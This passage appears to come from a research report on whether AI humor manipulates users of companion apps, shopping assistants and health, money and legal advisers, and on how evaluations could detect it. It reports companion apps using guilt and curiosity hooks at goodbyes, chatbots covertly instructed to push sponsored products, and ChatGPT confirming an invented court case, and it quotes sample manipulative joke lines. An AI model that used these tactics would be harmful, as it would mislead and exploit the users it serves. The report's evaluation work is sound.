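A misleading joke can do the most damage when an AI gives advice about health, money or law, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and may go unnoticed for years. The strongest evidence that AI changes what people choose comes from sales, and the clearest examples of manipulation in existing products come from companion apps. Hardly any of this evidence is about humor specifically, so any estimate of how much jokes add to the risk is mostly inference.

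### Companions that joke and tease

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Their companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer and grow attached. Most of the user's decisions are small, such as whether to keep talking tonight, pay for a better version or share something private, but a companion gets many chances to influence them. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions, some of which had lasted more than a year.

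Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps in November 2025. They counted 87 places where an app's information was unclear, missing or misleading and 100 where the app slanted the user's choices, for example by putting a large "subscribe" button next to a small "X". In Replika, the user's companion appears in the background of the subscription screen and reacts warmly when the user buys it something. A company that makes money this way has a reason to keep any joke that makes users fonder of their companion.

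Playfulness seems to be part of the appeal of AI companions. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, a researcher named Rocha includes playfulness and humor among the qualities that make Replika companions seem human. BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* describes a customized version of the chatbot Claude that is in a relationship with a woman in Massachusetts and calls itself "playful, confident, teasing, quick to laugh". *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for how models behave as companions, includes prompts in which the user is emotionally attached to the assistant's sense of humor.

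People who come for entertainment may also become attached. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 53% of users who mainly wanted entertainment described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". But some of them may have wanted a friend from the start, and none of these sources measured what the humor contributed.

### Four weeks with a friendlier AI

The best evidence on dependence comes from a trial that varied humor together with several other behaviors. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a quality that combined humor, displays of personality and emotion, claims of lived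 experience, personal disclosures and interest in the user.

In the first session, people rated the sociable versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, formal versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the sociable versions also showed more attachment. On average, they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap grew over the month.

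Of all participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence is forming. About one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a sociable version of the AI instead of a cold one. The sociable versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had made no measurable difference to emotional health or social life.

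This trial is larger and better controlled than any trial of AI humor, but it can't separate the effects of the jokes from those of the personal disclosures. The jokes might have caused the early appeal, which faded, while the disclosures caused the attachment, or the jokes might have caused both. The results also complicate the advice to joke in moderation. Moderately sociable versions produced the most attachment, while very sociable ones put people off. If humor works the same way, the amount people enjoy most could also make them most attached.

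Other activities can be habit-forming too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Companions also help some lonely people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt heard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely on a trip until her companion recommended a restaurant and claimed to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew it had made up the story, but it comforted her anyway. Banter can be worth having for its own sake for someone with nobody to joke with, and making a chatbot fun to talk to isn't manipulative in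 itself.

It is less clear whether the relief lasts. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Even practical use of AI may make people lonelier and reduce how much they see others. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person.

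These results don't contradict the evidence of relief, since a conversation with an AI can make someone feel better that evening and still replace a call to a friend. But 84% of the participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Someone who relies on an AI companion because they have few friends might feel worse without it.

### When the user says goodbye

The best-documented manipulation by companion apps happens when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

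In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, which brought the share across all six to about 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

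De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
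| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining about an unanswered question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protesting that it was too early to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begging the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

None of the tactics was humor, and the researchers did not record whether any of the apps' replies were funny, though some could have been. Grabbing someone's arm in a text chat might be playful, depending on the character, and "You're leaving already?" is close to the teasing line about sitting alone in the dark. The researchers also classified the conversations of 250 people who replied after a manipulative farewell, and only 3.8% responded with humor.

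People stayed because the hint made them curious or because some of the other tactics made them angry enough to write back, not because they were enjoying themselves. About 43% of the classified replies were polite, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. A joke might also keep people talking, since ignoring a friendly tease can feel rude, but nobody has tested this.

The extra time is small for most users. If each tactic worked equally well every night for a year, the protest about leaving early would add less than three hours and the hint about eight. People who feel responsible for the companion are more likely to be harmed. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that threatened suicide when she wanted to break up. Another participant began to doubt her decision to delete an app after an emotional farewell. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi they were going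 to unsubscribe, it replied that it would miss them deeply. All of these replies were pleading rather than funny.

Humor could have more effect on whether users object. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of Jessie's farewells and judged the company behind it. Begging and grabbing made them more inclined to quit the app, criticize it to others and hold the company legally responsible. The protest about leaving early affected only one of the four measures, and the hint affected none, although people recognized both as manipulative.

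De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a milder tone helps hide manipulation. If so, turning a plea into a joke might keep users in the chat without driving them away from the app. A company that watched only for complaints would then have no reason to remove the joke.

### Teenagers and the companion laws

In a survey that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, and 52% used one regularly. As many as a third of the users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person. But the month-long trial and the farewell experiments included only adults, so any claim about how teenagers respond to a joking companion is an inference.

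The effect may be stronger on teenagers, who are still learning how friends treat one another and may be less sure whether a companion that complains of being lonely is joking. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers who rely too much on companions, recommends letting users leave without guilt and says a chatbot should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when they go. Read strictly, that advice rules out the line about sitting in the dark, even as a joke.

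California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has three main requirements for all users and known minors:

- The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material.

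People harmed by a violation can sue. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires regular reminders to users of all ages that they are not talking to a human.

Neither law specifically forbids a companion from teasing a user who wants to leave. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement. A reminder every three hours also does little to counter a plea that works in under two minutes.

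A companion could even turn the reminder into a joke: "My lawyers want you to know I'm not real. Lawyers, honestly." This would inform the user while inviting them not to take the information seriously. The law requires the reminder to be clear, so a court might reject the joke version. But humor doesn't always obscure a disclosure, as the burger ads showed.

### A joke beside a price

A conversation with a shopping assistant usually lasts minutes, and the customer can often return a bad purchase. But the seller gains directly when the customer buys, and many people already take a chatbot's advice on what to buy. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults. Among those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. About the same share had decided against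 a purchase because of one, so the advice can also save people money.

Advertising in chatbots grew quickly in 2026. ChatGPT showed its first ads in February. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there by late October, and the company was extending ads to 89 countries in total. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the system interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation and auctions the sponsored placements.

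gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that text ads appear below the chat in a section labeled "sponsored", and that Plus and Pro subscribers see none. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the ads and answers do stay separate, ChatGPT will not use humor to promote an advertiser's products.

The jokes could still help the ads by accident. People liked pens and energy drinks more when they appeared beside cartoons, and an ad just below a funny reply is in much the same position. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) also announced better tools for measuring whether ads work. If a company found that ads did better after playful replies, it would have a reason to make its chatbot more playful, even if no joke promoted anything.

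The risk is greater when the same model makes the joke and the paid recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. When the search engine listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. When the chatbot only listed them first, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22% of the people who used that chatbot noticed any bias.

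The experiment did not vary humor, but it suggests how a joke might help a seller. The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, so praise could not explain why some people chose them and others did not. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them unenthusiastically. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but a joke about a rival product could have the same effect as a caveat. For example, "The cheaper headphones are great if you mainly listen to silence" makes the headphones sound bad without naming a fault that the customer could check.

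*How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen in which 643 people interacted with AI products that made either friendly or sarcastic jokes. Sarcasm made an AI in the role of a servant much less appealing, but it did little harm to one in the role of a partner, because people took the teasing as banter between equals.

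Comparing two kinds of joke suggests that the speaker's social role matters. Customers may punish an ordinary shop assistant for mocking them but accept the same remark from a product that presents itself as a friend. Companies that want to use teasing to sell therefore have a reason to make their assistants more like companions. The comparison can't show, however, whether joking sells more than not joking.

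The most favorable evidence for humor that accompanies a product is still the joking disclosure in the backpack ad, which raised only people's stated interest in buying.

When an assistant jokes probably matters more than how often. An opening remark about the weather may make the customer like the assistant slightly more, but the customer hasn't yet seen a product or a price. A joke in the same sentence as the price comes just as the customer is deciding whether it is too high. Besides making the assistant more likable, the joke can interrupt an objection or make the cost seem trivial. The farewell experiments show how much one well-timed sentence can influence people. Everyone had the same kind of chat with Jessie beforehand, and people were as susceptible to the hint after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

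A joke may also make customers take a disclosed payment less seriously. For example, an assistant might say, "Full disclosure, the manufacturer pays for this suggestion. I was hoping for a yacht." But the joke can't weaken customers' protection much, because plain disclosure gave them little in the e-book experiment. A "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

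### Advice about health, money and law

When people ask an AI for advice, it is often unclear who gains from the answer. The owner of a general-purpose assistant has little to gain from whether someone takes a particular medicine, but a clinic, a fund company or a law firm looking for clients may earn a lot of money from its assistant's advice. The conversation can be a single question or continue for years. Users often ask because they can't judge the answer themselves.

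Even a very small effect can be costly when people are choosing investments. Suppose a joke leads one person in a hundred to make the worse choice. The e-books in the sales experiment cost $7.40 on average, so the loss would be at most about 7 cents per shopper. Now suppose each person invests $10,000 for thirty years, with 5% annual growth before fees. A fund charging 1.5% a year would leave an investor about $13,000 worse off than one charging 0.2%. If the joke led one investor in a hundred to choose the more expensive fund, the average loss would be about $130. An experiment would need many thousands of participants to detect a change of one in a hundred.

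Mistakes in health and law can cause harm that money can't repair. A patient who ignores a warning about two medicines may suffer permanent harm, and a tenant who misses a deadline may lose their home. Professionals can make mistakes with AI too. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. The case didn't involve humor, but it shows how easily people can accept a confident answer instead of checking it.

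The evidence on whether friendliness makes people rely on AI advice is limited. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people relied on the sociable versions about 2.7 points more on a 100-point scale that covered acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Yet people did not find the sociable versions any more helpful. If they still acted on those versions' advice more often, some of that reliance probably had nothing to do with how good the advice was. The difference is small, though, and the trial did not test whether people followed bad advice.

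In earlier research on health advice, a conversational style made false claims more believable, but jokes briefly lowered trust in a voice assistant, perhaps because people expect a health adviser to be serious.

Humor can also help people act on good advice. Someone might put off a bowel cancer test because mailing a sample embarrasses them. A joke about the world's least popular parcel could make the test easier to talk about, and the person would still know why it matters. The best evidence for this use is the German podcast that reduced fears about organ donation. The evidence for using a joke to soften an order is weaker, since the helmet and vaccine jokes did not reduce resistance.

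It therefore matters whether a joke makes light of an obstacle or a danger. Embarrassment about a test is an obstacle, so making it seem smaller helps the patient. But drowsiness from a medicine is dangerous for anyone who drives, and "This may make you sleepy, so you finally have an excuse to skip the gym" presents it as a benefit. A plain reply would tell the patient not to drive until they know how the medicine affects them. Similarly, a joke about being afraid to open bank statements may get someone to open them, but a joke about a fee may get them to ignore it.

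An AI may also be unable to tell how someone has taken a joke about a danger. A doctor can notice a patient's nervous laugh and ask what is wrong. In a text conversation, the AI sees only what the patient types, and "haha ok" could come from someone who is amused or someone who is worried.

Uncertainty is even easier to hide than a danger, because users can look up a fee but not how reliable an answer is. Suppose a tenant asks how long they have to respond to an eviction notice, and the answer depends on local rules that the AI hasn't checked. The AI could reply, "Probably ten days, though the only place I've ever been thrown out of is a browser tab." The joke distracts the tenant from the word "probably", which is the only sign of doubt. "Probably ten days, but it could be less, so check the notice today" is just as short and tells the tenant what to do.

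A medical or legal assistant should also state its limits plainly and keep any joke in a separate sentence, since joking about a weakness can make the weakness seem less real. Nobody has tested this with an AI adviser.

A second opinion would catch many of these mistakes, but people who have an AI may seek one less often. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, some people who gave up AI for two weeks said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. A friend who hears about the fund hasn't been laughing with the adviser, so they may just say that 1.5% is a lot. But friends can also be wrong about pensions, and many people have nobody to ask.

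### How the three settings compare

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| | Companions | Sales | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of one decision | Usually low, but decisions recur for months or years | Usually low, higher for large purchases | Often high and sometimes irreversible |
| Company's incentive | Strong, because attachment brings in money | Strong, because each sale brings in money | Weak for a neutral adviser, strong for one on commission |
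| Evidence that AI influences people | Strong for farewells, moderate for attachment | Strong for choices of e-books | Moderate for belief in false claims, weak for harmful decisions |
| Evidence about humor itself | Very weak, since trials combine it with other traits | Weak, mostly intentions to buy | Weak, mostly from research on people |

An adviser on commission is the most worrying case because it combines the high stakes of advice with a salesperson's incentives, and researchers have hardly studied it. Companions come next for people who are lonely, young or already attached, though for most other users a teasing goodbye is a minor annoyance. A joking shop assistant is the least serious case when the product is cheap and easy to return, although many small losses could still add up to a large gain for the seller.

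The settings also overlap. In Kirk and colleagues' pre-trial survey, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants rather than companion apps. Someone may joke with the same assistant every evening for months and then ask it about a pension. No experiment has tested whether that history makes people check the advice less. If it does, removing the joke beside the fee would not be enough, because the earlier jokes would already have made the person less careful.

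## How could an evaluation detect manipulative use of humor?

An evaluation could check whether an AI jokes more about prices, risks and goodbyes when its operator has something to gain, and whether those jokes lead people to accept more bad advice. The main manipulation tests check neither. They count guilt trips, false promises and similar tactics but have no category for humor, so they would detect a misleading joke only if it fit another category.

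### What do existing tests count?

The most thorough test is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or nutritional supplements. Before choosing, about two-thirds talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to steer them toward one option. The others read cards that favored one option.

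The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how well the conversation changes what people believe and do. They measured propensity in the policy conversations by looking for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
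- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive anyone. Yet the version that used more tactics was often no better at changing people's minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less persuasion. A test of humor would therefore need to measure both how often a model jokes at sensitive moments and how the jokes affect people.

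The investment experiment resembles the case of the investor with $10,000. People divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their strategy. More people changed their minds after talking to the AI than after reading the cards, and more staked the bonus. But neither fund was a bad choice, so the experiment shows that people followed the model's advice but doesn't show that they chose badly.

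Some jokes would fit one of the eight tactics. A labeler might count the companion's line about sitting in the dark as an appeal to guilt, for example. But the adviser's joke about its pay matches none of the eight.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior. The closest to humor is "user retention", in which a chatbot tries to make friends with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. The 14 models did this in 77% of the relevant conversations, with rates from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. All of these models are now old, and the prompts were designed to bring out bad behavior, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in current products. Each test is also a single prompt and reply, so the benchmark can't capture behavior such as a teasing goodbye after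 a long chat.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models try to persuade, rather than whether they succeed. In its Attempt to Persuade Eval, a model is told to persuade a simulated user on one of 600 topics, from harmless opinions to terrorism, and another model judges whether it tried. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test on newer models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

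This test can't show what a joke adds to a sales pitch, because the pitch counts as an attempt with or without the joke. A joke next to a mention of a fee might not count at all, since the definition of an attempt requires an "apparent goal" of influencing someone.

Companion benchmarks come closer to detecting manipulative humor. INTIMA classifies replies by whether they encourage companionship or maintain boundaries, but a joke could do either. The farewell test of companion apps covers one of the right moments, when a user says goodbye, but its categories are for pleas and pressure, with none for jokes.

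AI companies also test for manipulation before releasing models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation alongside assessments of weapons and hacking risks, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation. Neither treats humor as a separate risk. Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model whose jokes led users to buy expensive funds slightly more often would probably fall below that threshold, even if the losses added up across millions of users.

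A fixed list of tactics will miss any that its writers did not think of. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran experiments with 19,145 people, some of whom discussed immigration or the minimum wage with one of seven models, and then used AI to find the models' strategies in the transcripts. The same method could detect humor if the models joked often enough.

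### Does the joking change with the incentive?

An AI adviser that jokes when it mentions a fee may joke just as much throughout the conversation. To find out whether it jokes to make a sale, testers could run the same conversations under three sets of instructions, none of which mention humor, and compare where the jokes appear. One set would give the adviser no target, another would tell it to sell as much of the 1.5% fund as possible, and the third would tell it to keep users talking.

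In each conversation, a simulated user would ask about the fund's price and risks, turn it down once and later say goodbye. Testers would also need an ordinary moment for comparison, such as when the adviser describes one of the fund's benefits.

The table shows how the results might look for three of these moments. All the figures are invented.

| Adviser's instructions | Joke beside the fee | Joke beside a benefit | Joke after the goodbye |
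|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Sell the fund | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Keep users talking | 7% | 7% | 20% |

With the sales target, the AI jokes beside the fee 9 percentage points more often and beside a benefit 2 points more often. A livelier manner might explain a 2-point increase in both places, but not the other 7 points beside the fee. With 1,000 conversations per version, chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large. The retention target has a similar effect on joking at goodbyes.

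Testers could then switch the target to a fund that charges 0.2%. The low fee is now a selling point, so an adviser that jokes to help the sale should have less reason to joke about it. If it still jokes about the fee as often, the sales target may have made it joke about money in general.

A model can pass this test and still mislead people. If training has given it a habit of joking about bad news, it will joke when it mentions the fee under all three sets of instructions, and investors may overlook the fee each time. Testers should report the total number of jokes at sensitive moments as well as the change between versions, and record whether replies that joke also state the cost in dollars.

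The instructions a company gives a model in a real product may matter more than the model itself. Kran and colleagues report that they could not systematically test commercial chatbots' private instructions. This gap is important for humor because a company that wants a playful assistant will usually ask for one in those instructions. A test of the model without them could find hardly any jokes even if the product jokes in every reply.

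### How reliably can people and models label humor?

The incentive test works only if someone can identify the jokes, which can be difficult because a joke has to be meant to amuse. "Your money must be very well rested" is clearly a joke, but "This fund is not for the faint-hearted" could be a joke, a cliché or a warning. Deciding whether a reply contains a joke should still be easier than deciding how funny it is, since people often disagree about how funny something is.

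In the DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label manipulative tactics. Its agreement with human labels depended heavily on how difficult the examples were. Its labels matched those of experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched those of ordinary people only 57.3% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

Experts also labeled a small number of the difficult examples. Their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below zero. These examples may have no reliable answer, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong.

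Labelers will probably find it difficult to answer questions like "Does this joke make the fee seem smaller?" They would do better with simpler ones, such as whether there is a joke, who or what it makes fun of, and which fact it accompanies. An experiment on users can then measure whether the joke misleads anyone.

Even a good labeler will flag many serious replies as jokes when jokes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a joke, and a model correctly labels 95% of the replies with jokes and 95% of those without. It will find about 48 of the jokes but also flag about 48 of the 950 serious replies, so half of the replies it flags will be serious.

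If these errors are equally common in every version of the adviser, they make the differences between versions look smaller. The problem is bigger if the model mistakes a salesperson's enthusiasm for humor, because the sales version will then seem to joke more than it does. People should therefore check a random sample from each version without knowing which instructions the adviser had.

Using several AI labelers also helps. Kran and colleagues used one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that Google's labeler rated Google's models as less biased toward Google's products than the other two labelers did.

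### Can testers detect humor inside the model?

Researchers who can see a model's internal activity may not have to rely on its words alone. Anthropic's 2025 research on "persona vectors" gives one method. The researchers gave a model opposite instructions, for example to be humorous or to be serious, and had it answer the same questions both ways. They subtracted the model's average internal activity under one instruction from its average under the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the trait. The research mainly covered evil, sycophancy and making things up, but it also included humor.

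Testers could measure how far the adviser's internal activity moves in the humor direction as it writes each word. If this measurement rose just before the adviser mentioned the fee when it had a sales target, but not when it had none, that would support the results from labeling. The measurement might also detect dry remarks that labelers miss.

The reading would not show a joke's purpose, since a joke that calms a frightened patient could produce the same reading as one that distracts an investor. Jokes also tend to come with warmth and informal language, so the direction might partly track those instead. Testers could check this by comparing readings from warm replies without jokes to readings from cold or sarcastic jokes.

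The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with downloadable weights. For most commercial assistants, only the company could run the test, and it may not want to publish an unflattering result. For now, internal measures are most useful for choosing which conversations people should read.

### A trial with sound and flawed advice

To find out whether a joke harms people's decisions, researchers have to test it on people, with both sound and flawed advice. In the simplest design, each person receives one recommendation. Half of the recommendations are for a fund that charges 0.2% a year, and half are for an otherwise identical fund that charges 1.5%. Half of each kind include a joke about the fee, which makes four groups.

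Every reply would state the fee, and everyone would know what similar funds charge, so people could spot the flaw. Each joking reply would have a plain version with the same facts. The researchers would also pay people a bonus based on the fund's return after fees, so a bad choice would cost them money.

Some participants would leave with a mistaken idea of what a reasonable fee is, so the researchers would have to correct it afterwards. There is some evidence that this can work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI persuade people to believe conspiracy theories and found that later corrections could reverse the effect.

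The following results are invented to show how the analysis would work.

| | Plain reply | Joking reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept sound advice | 80% | 84% |
| People who accept flawed advice | 40% | 52% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 40 | 32 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| Readiness to accept | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Discrimination is how well people tell sound advice from flawed advice. Researchers often measure it with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from studies of how people detect faint signals. In this model, each recommendation gives people an impression of its quality, and they accept it if the impression is good enough. Sound advice makes a better impression on average, but the impressions overlap because people notice different things. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed advice, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero,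 people cannot tell the two apart.

To calculate d′, researchers convert each percentage into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it, and subtract the second z-score from the first. For the plain reply, 80% becomes 0.842 and 40% becomes −0.253, so d′ is 1.095. For the joking reply, 84% becomes 0.994 and 52% becomes 0.050, so d′ is 0.944.

Readiness to accept, the average of the same two z-scores, rises from 0.29 to 0.52. So the joke makes people more willing to take any advice, good or bad, and slightly worse at telling the two apart.

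The gap in percentage points doesn't separate greater readiness to accept advice from poorer discrimination. Acceptance of sound advice is already high and has little room to grow, so greater readiness alone would narrow the gap, even if people could tell the funds apart as well as before. If d′ had stayed at 1.10 while acceptance of flawed advice rose to 52%, acceptance of sound advice would have reached about 87%, leaving a gap of 35 points. The gap shrank by 8 points, so about 5 of those come from greater readiness and the other 3 from poorer discrimination.

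Whether the joke does more harm than good depends on how often the advice is flawed. For every 100 people who receive each kind of advice, the joke leads 4 more to accept sound advice and 12 more to accept flawed advice. If missing a good fund costs as much as buying a bad one, people are better off with the joke as long as fewer than a quarter of the recommendations are flawed. A neutral adviser might stay below that rate, but earning a commission on expensive funds could push an adviser above it.

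Suppose the joke raised the average likability rating from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 7, whichever fund the adviser recommended. A company that measured only likability would see happier customers and have no sign that some of them had bought the wrong fund.

Real experiments show the same weakness in such ratings. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, people enjoyed talking to two versions of the AI almost equally on average (4.08 and 4.09 out of 5), though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. They rated the more manipulative version only slightly less objective, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

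People can rate an AI more highly when it misleads them. In a study by Costello and colleagues, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory with some people and against one with others. Those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

### How many people would it take?

Most experiments on AI humor have been too small to detect the effects that research on people suggests. The table shows how many participants a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the given size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

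| Effect to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of humor among people (d = 0.26) | 230 | 460 |
| Acceptance of flawed advice rises from 40% to 52% | 270 | 530 |
| Joke's effect is 0.26 larger for flawed advice than for sound advice | 460 | 1,860 |
| d′ falls from 1.10 to 0.94, with one decision per person | 2,600 | 10,400 |

Dregger and colleagues' film chatbot experiment had about 34 people per group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.68 or larger, far above the average effect of 0.26.

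The third row of the table tests an interaction, in this case whether the joke has more effect on people who get flawed advice. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the researchers must estimate the joke's effect twice, each time with only half of the participants, and then compare two uncertain estimates. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, the required number of participants quadruples again, to about 7,400.

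Detecting the fall in d′ takes so many people because the fall is small and a single yes or no reveals little about how well someone judges advice. Researchers could recruit fewer people by asking each of them for several decisions. If everyone judged 20 funds, 520 people would make as many decisions as 10,400 people judging one each. The trial would need somewhat more than 520 people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. People who see 20 recommendations in a row may also start checking fees more carefully than they would at home.

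The trial would also need many jokes. If everyone read the same line about the adviser's pay, the result might apply only to that line. With 40 matched pairs, researchers could estimate how much the effect varies from joke to joke, and a few bad jokes would not determine the outcome.

A company could start with the smaller comparison. About 530 people would be enough to find out whether a joke makes people 12 percentage points more likely to accept flawed advice, and an effect of that size would be reason enough to remove the joke from beside the fee. The larger trial would show whether the joke also makes people worse at judging advice or only more likely to agree with it. Trials of that size are feasible, since both the DeepMind experiments and those by Chen and colleagues had more than 10,000 participants.

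### Where could the tests go wrong?

Removing a joke also makes a reply shorter and often less friendly, so the trial would need a third version that replaces the joke with an equally long and friendly remark, as in "The annual fee is 1.5%, and thank you for all the detail you've given me." That would mean six groups instead of four and 50% more participants. The remark would also have to avoid inviting questions about the fee, as "I'm happy to go through it with you" would, because the joke doesn't invite them.

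Results from one country may not apply in another. In the DeepMind experiments, results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, although the AI used the same general approach everywhere. Humor would probably add to such differences, since many jokes aren't funny in translation. Local writers could supply new jokes, but the researchers would then be comparing different jokes as well as different countries. Asking participants how funny they found the jokes would help explain any differences.

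Results may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues found that instructions to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less so, reducing its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The effect of instructions to be funny could vary as much between models, which also differ in how well they joke.

Simulated users make testing cheap, but they can't replace people when measuring a joke's effects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, measures how well language models persuade other language models. A model playing an investor can reply "haha", but there is no reason to expect that working out a punchline will distract it from a fee, as it might distract a person. The model could also ignore a joke that would charm a person.

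Simulated users are more useful for finding out when an adviser jokes, but they can distort those results too. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones. An adviser may likewise joke more or less with a simulated user, depending on whether that user jokes back. Testers should repeat part of the incentive test with real people.

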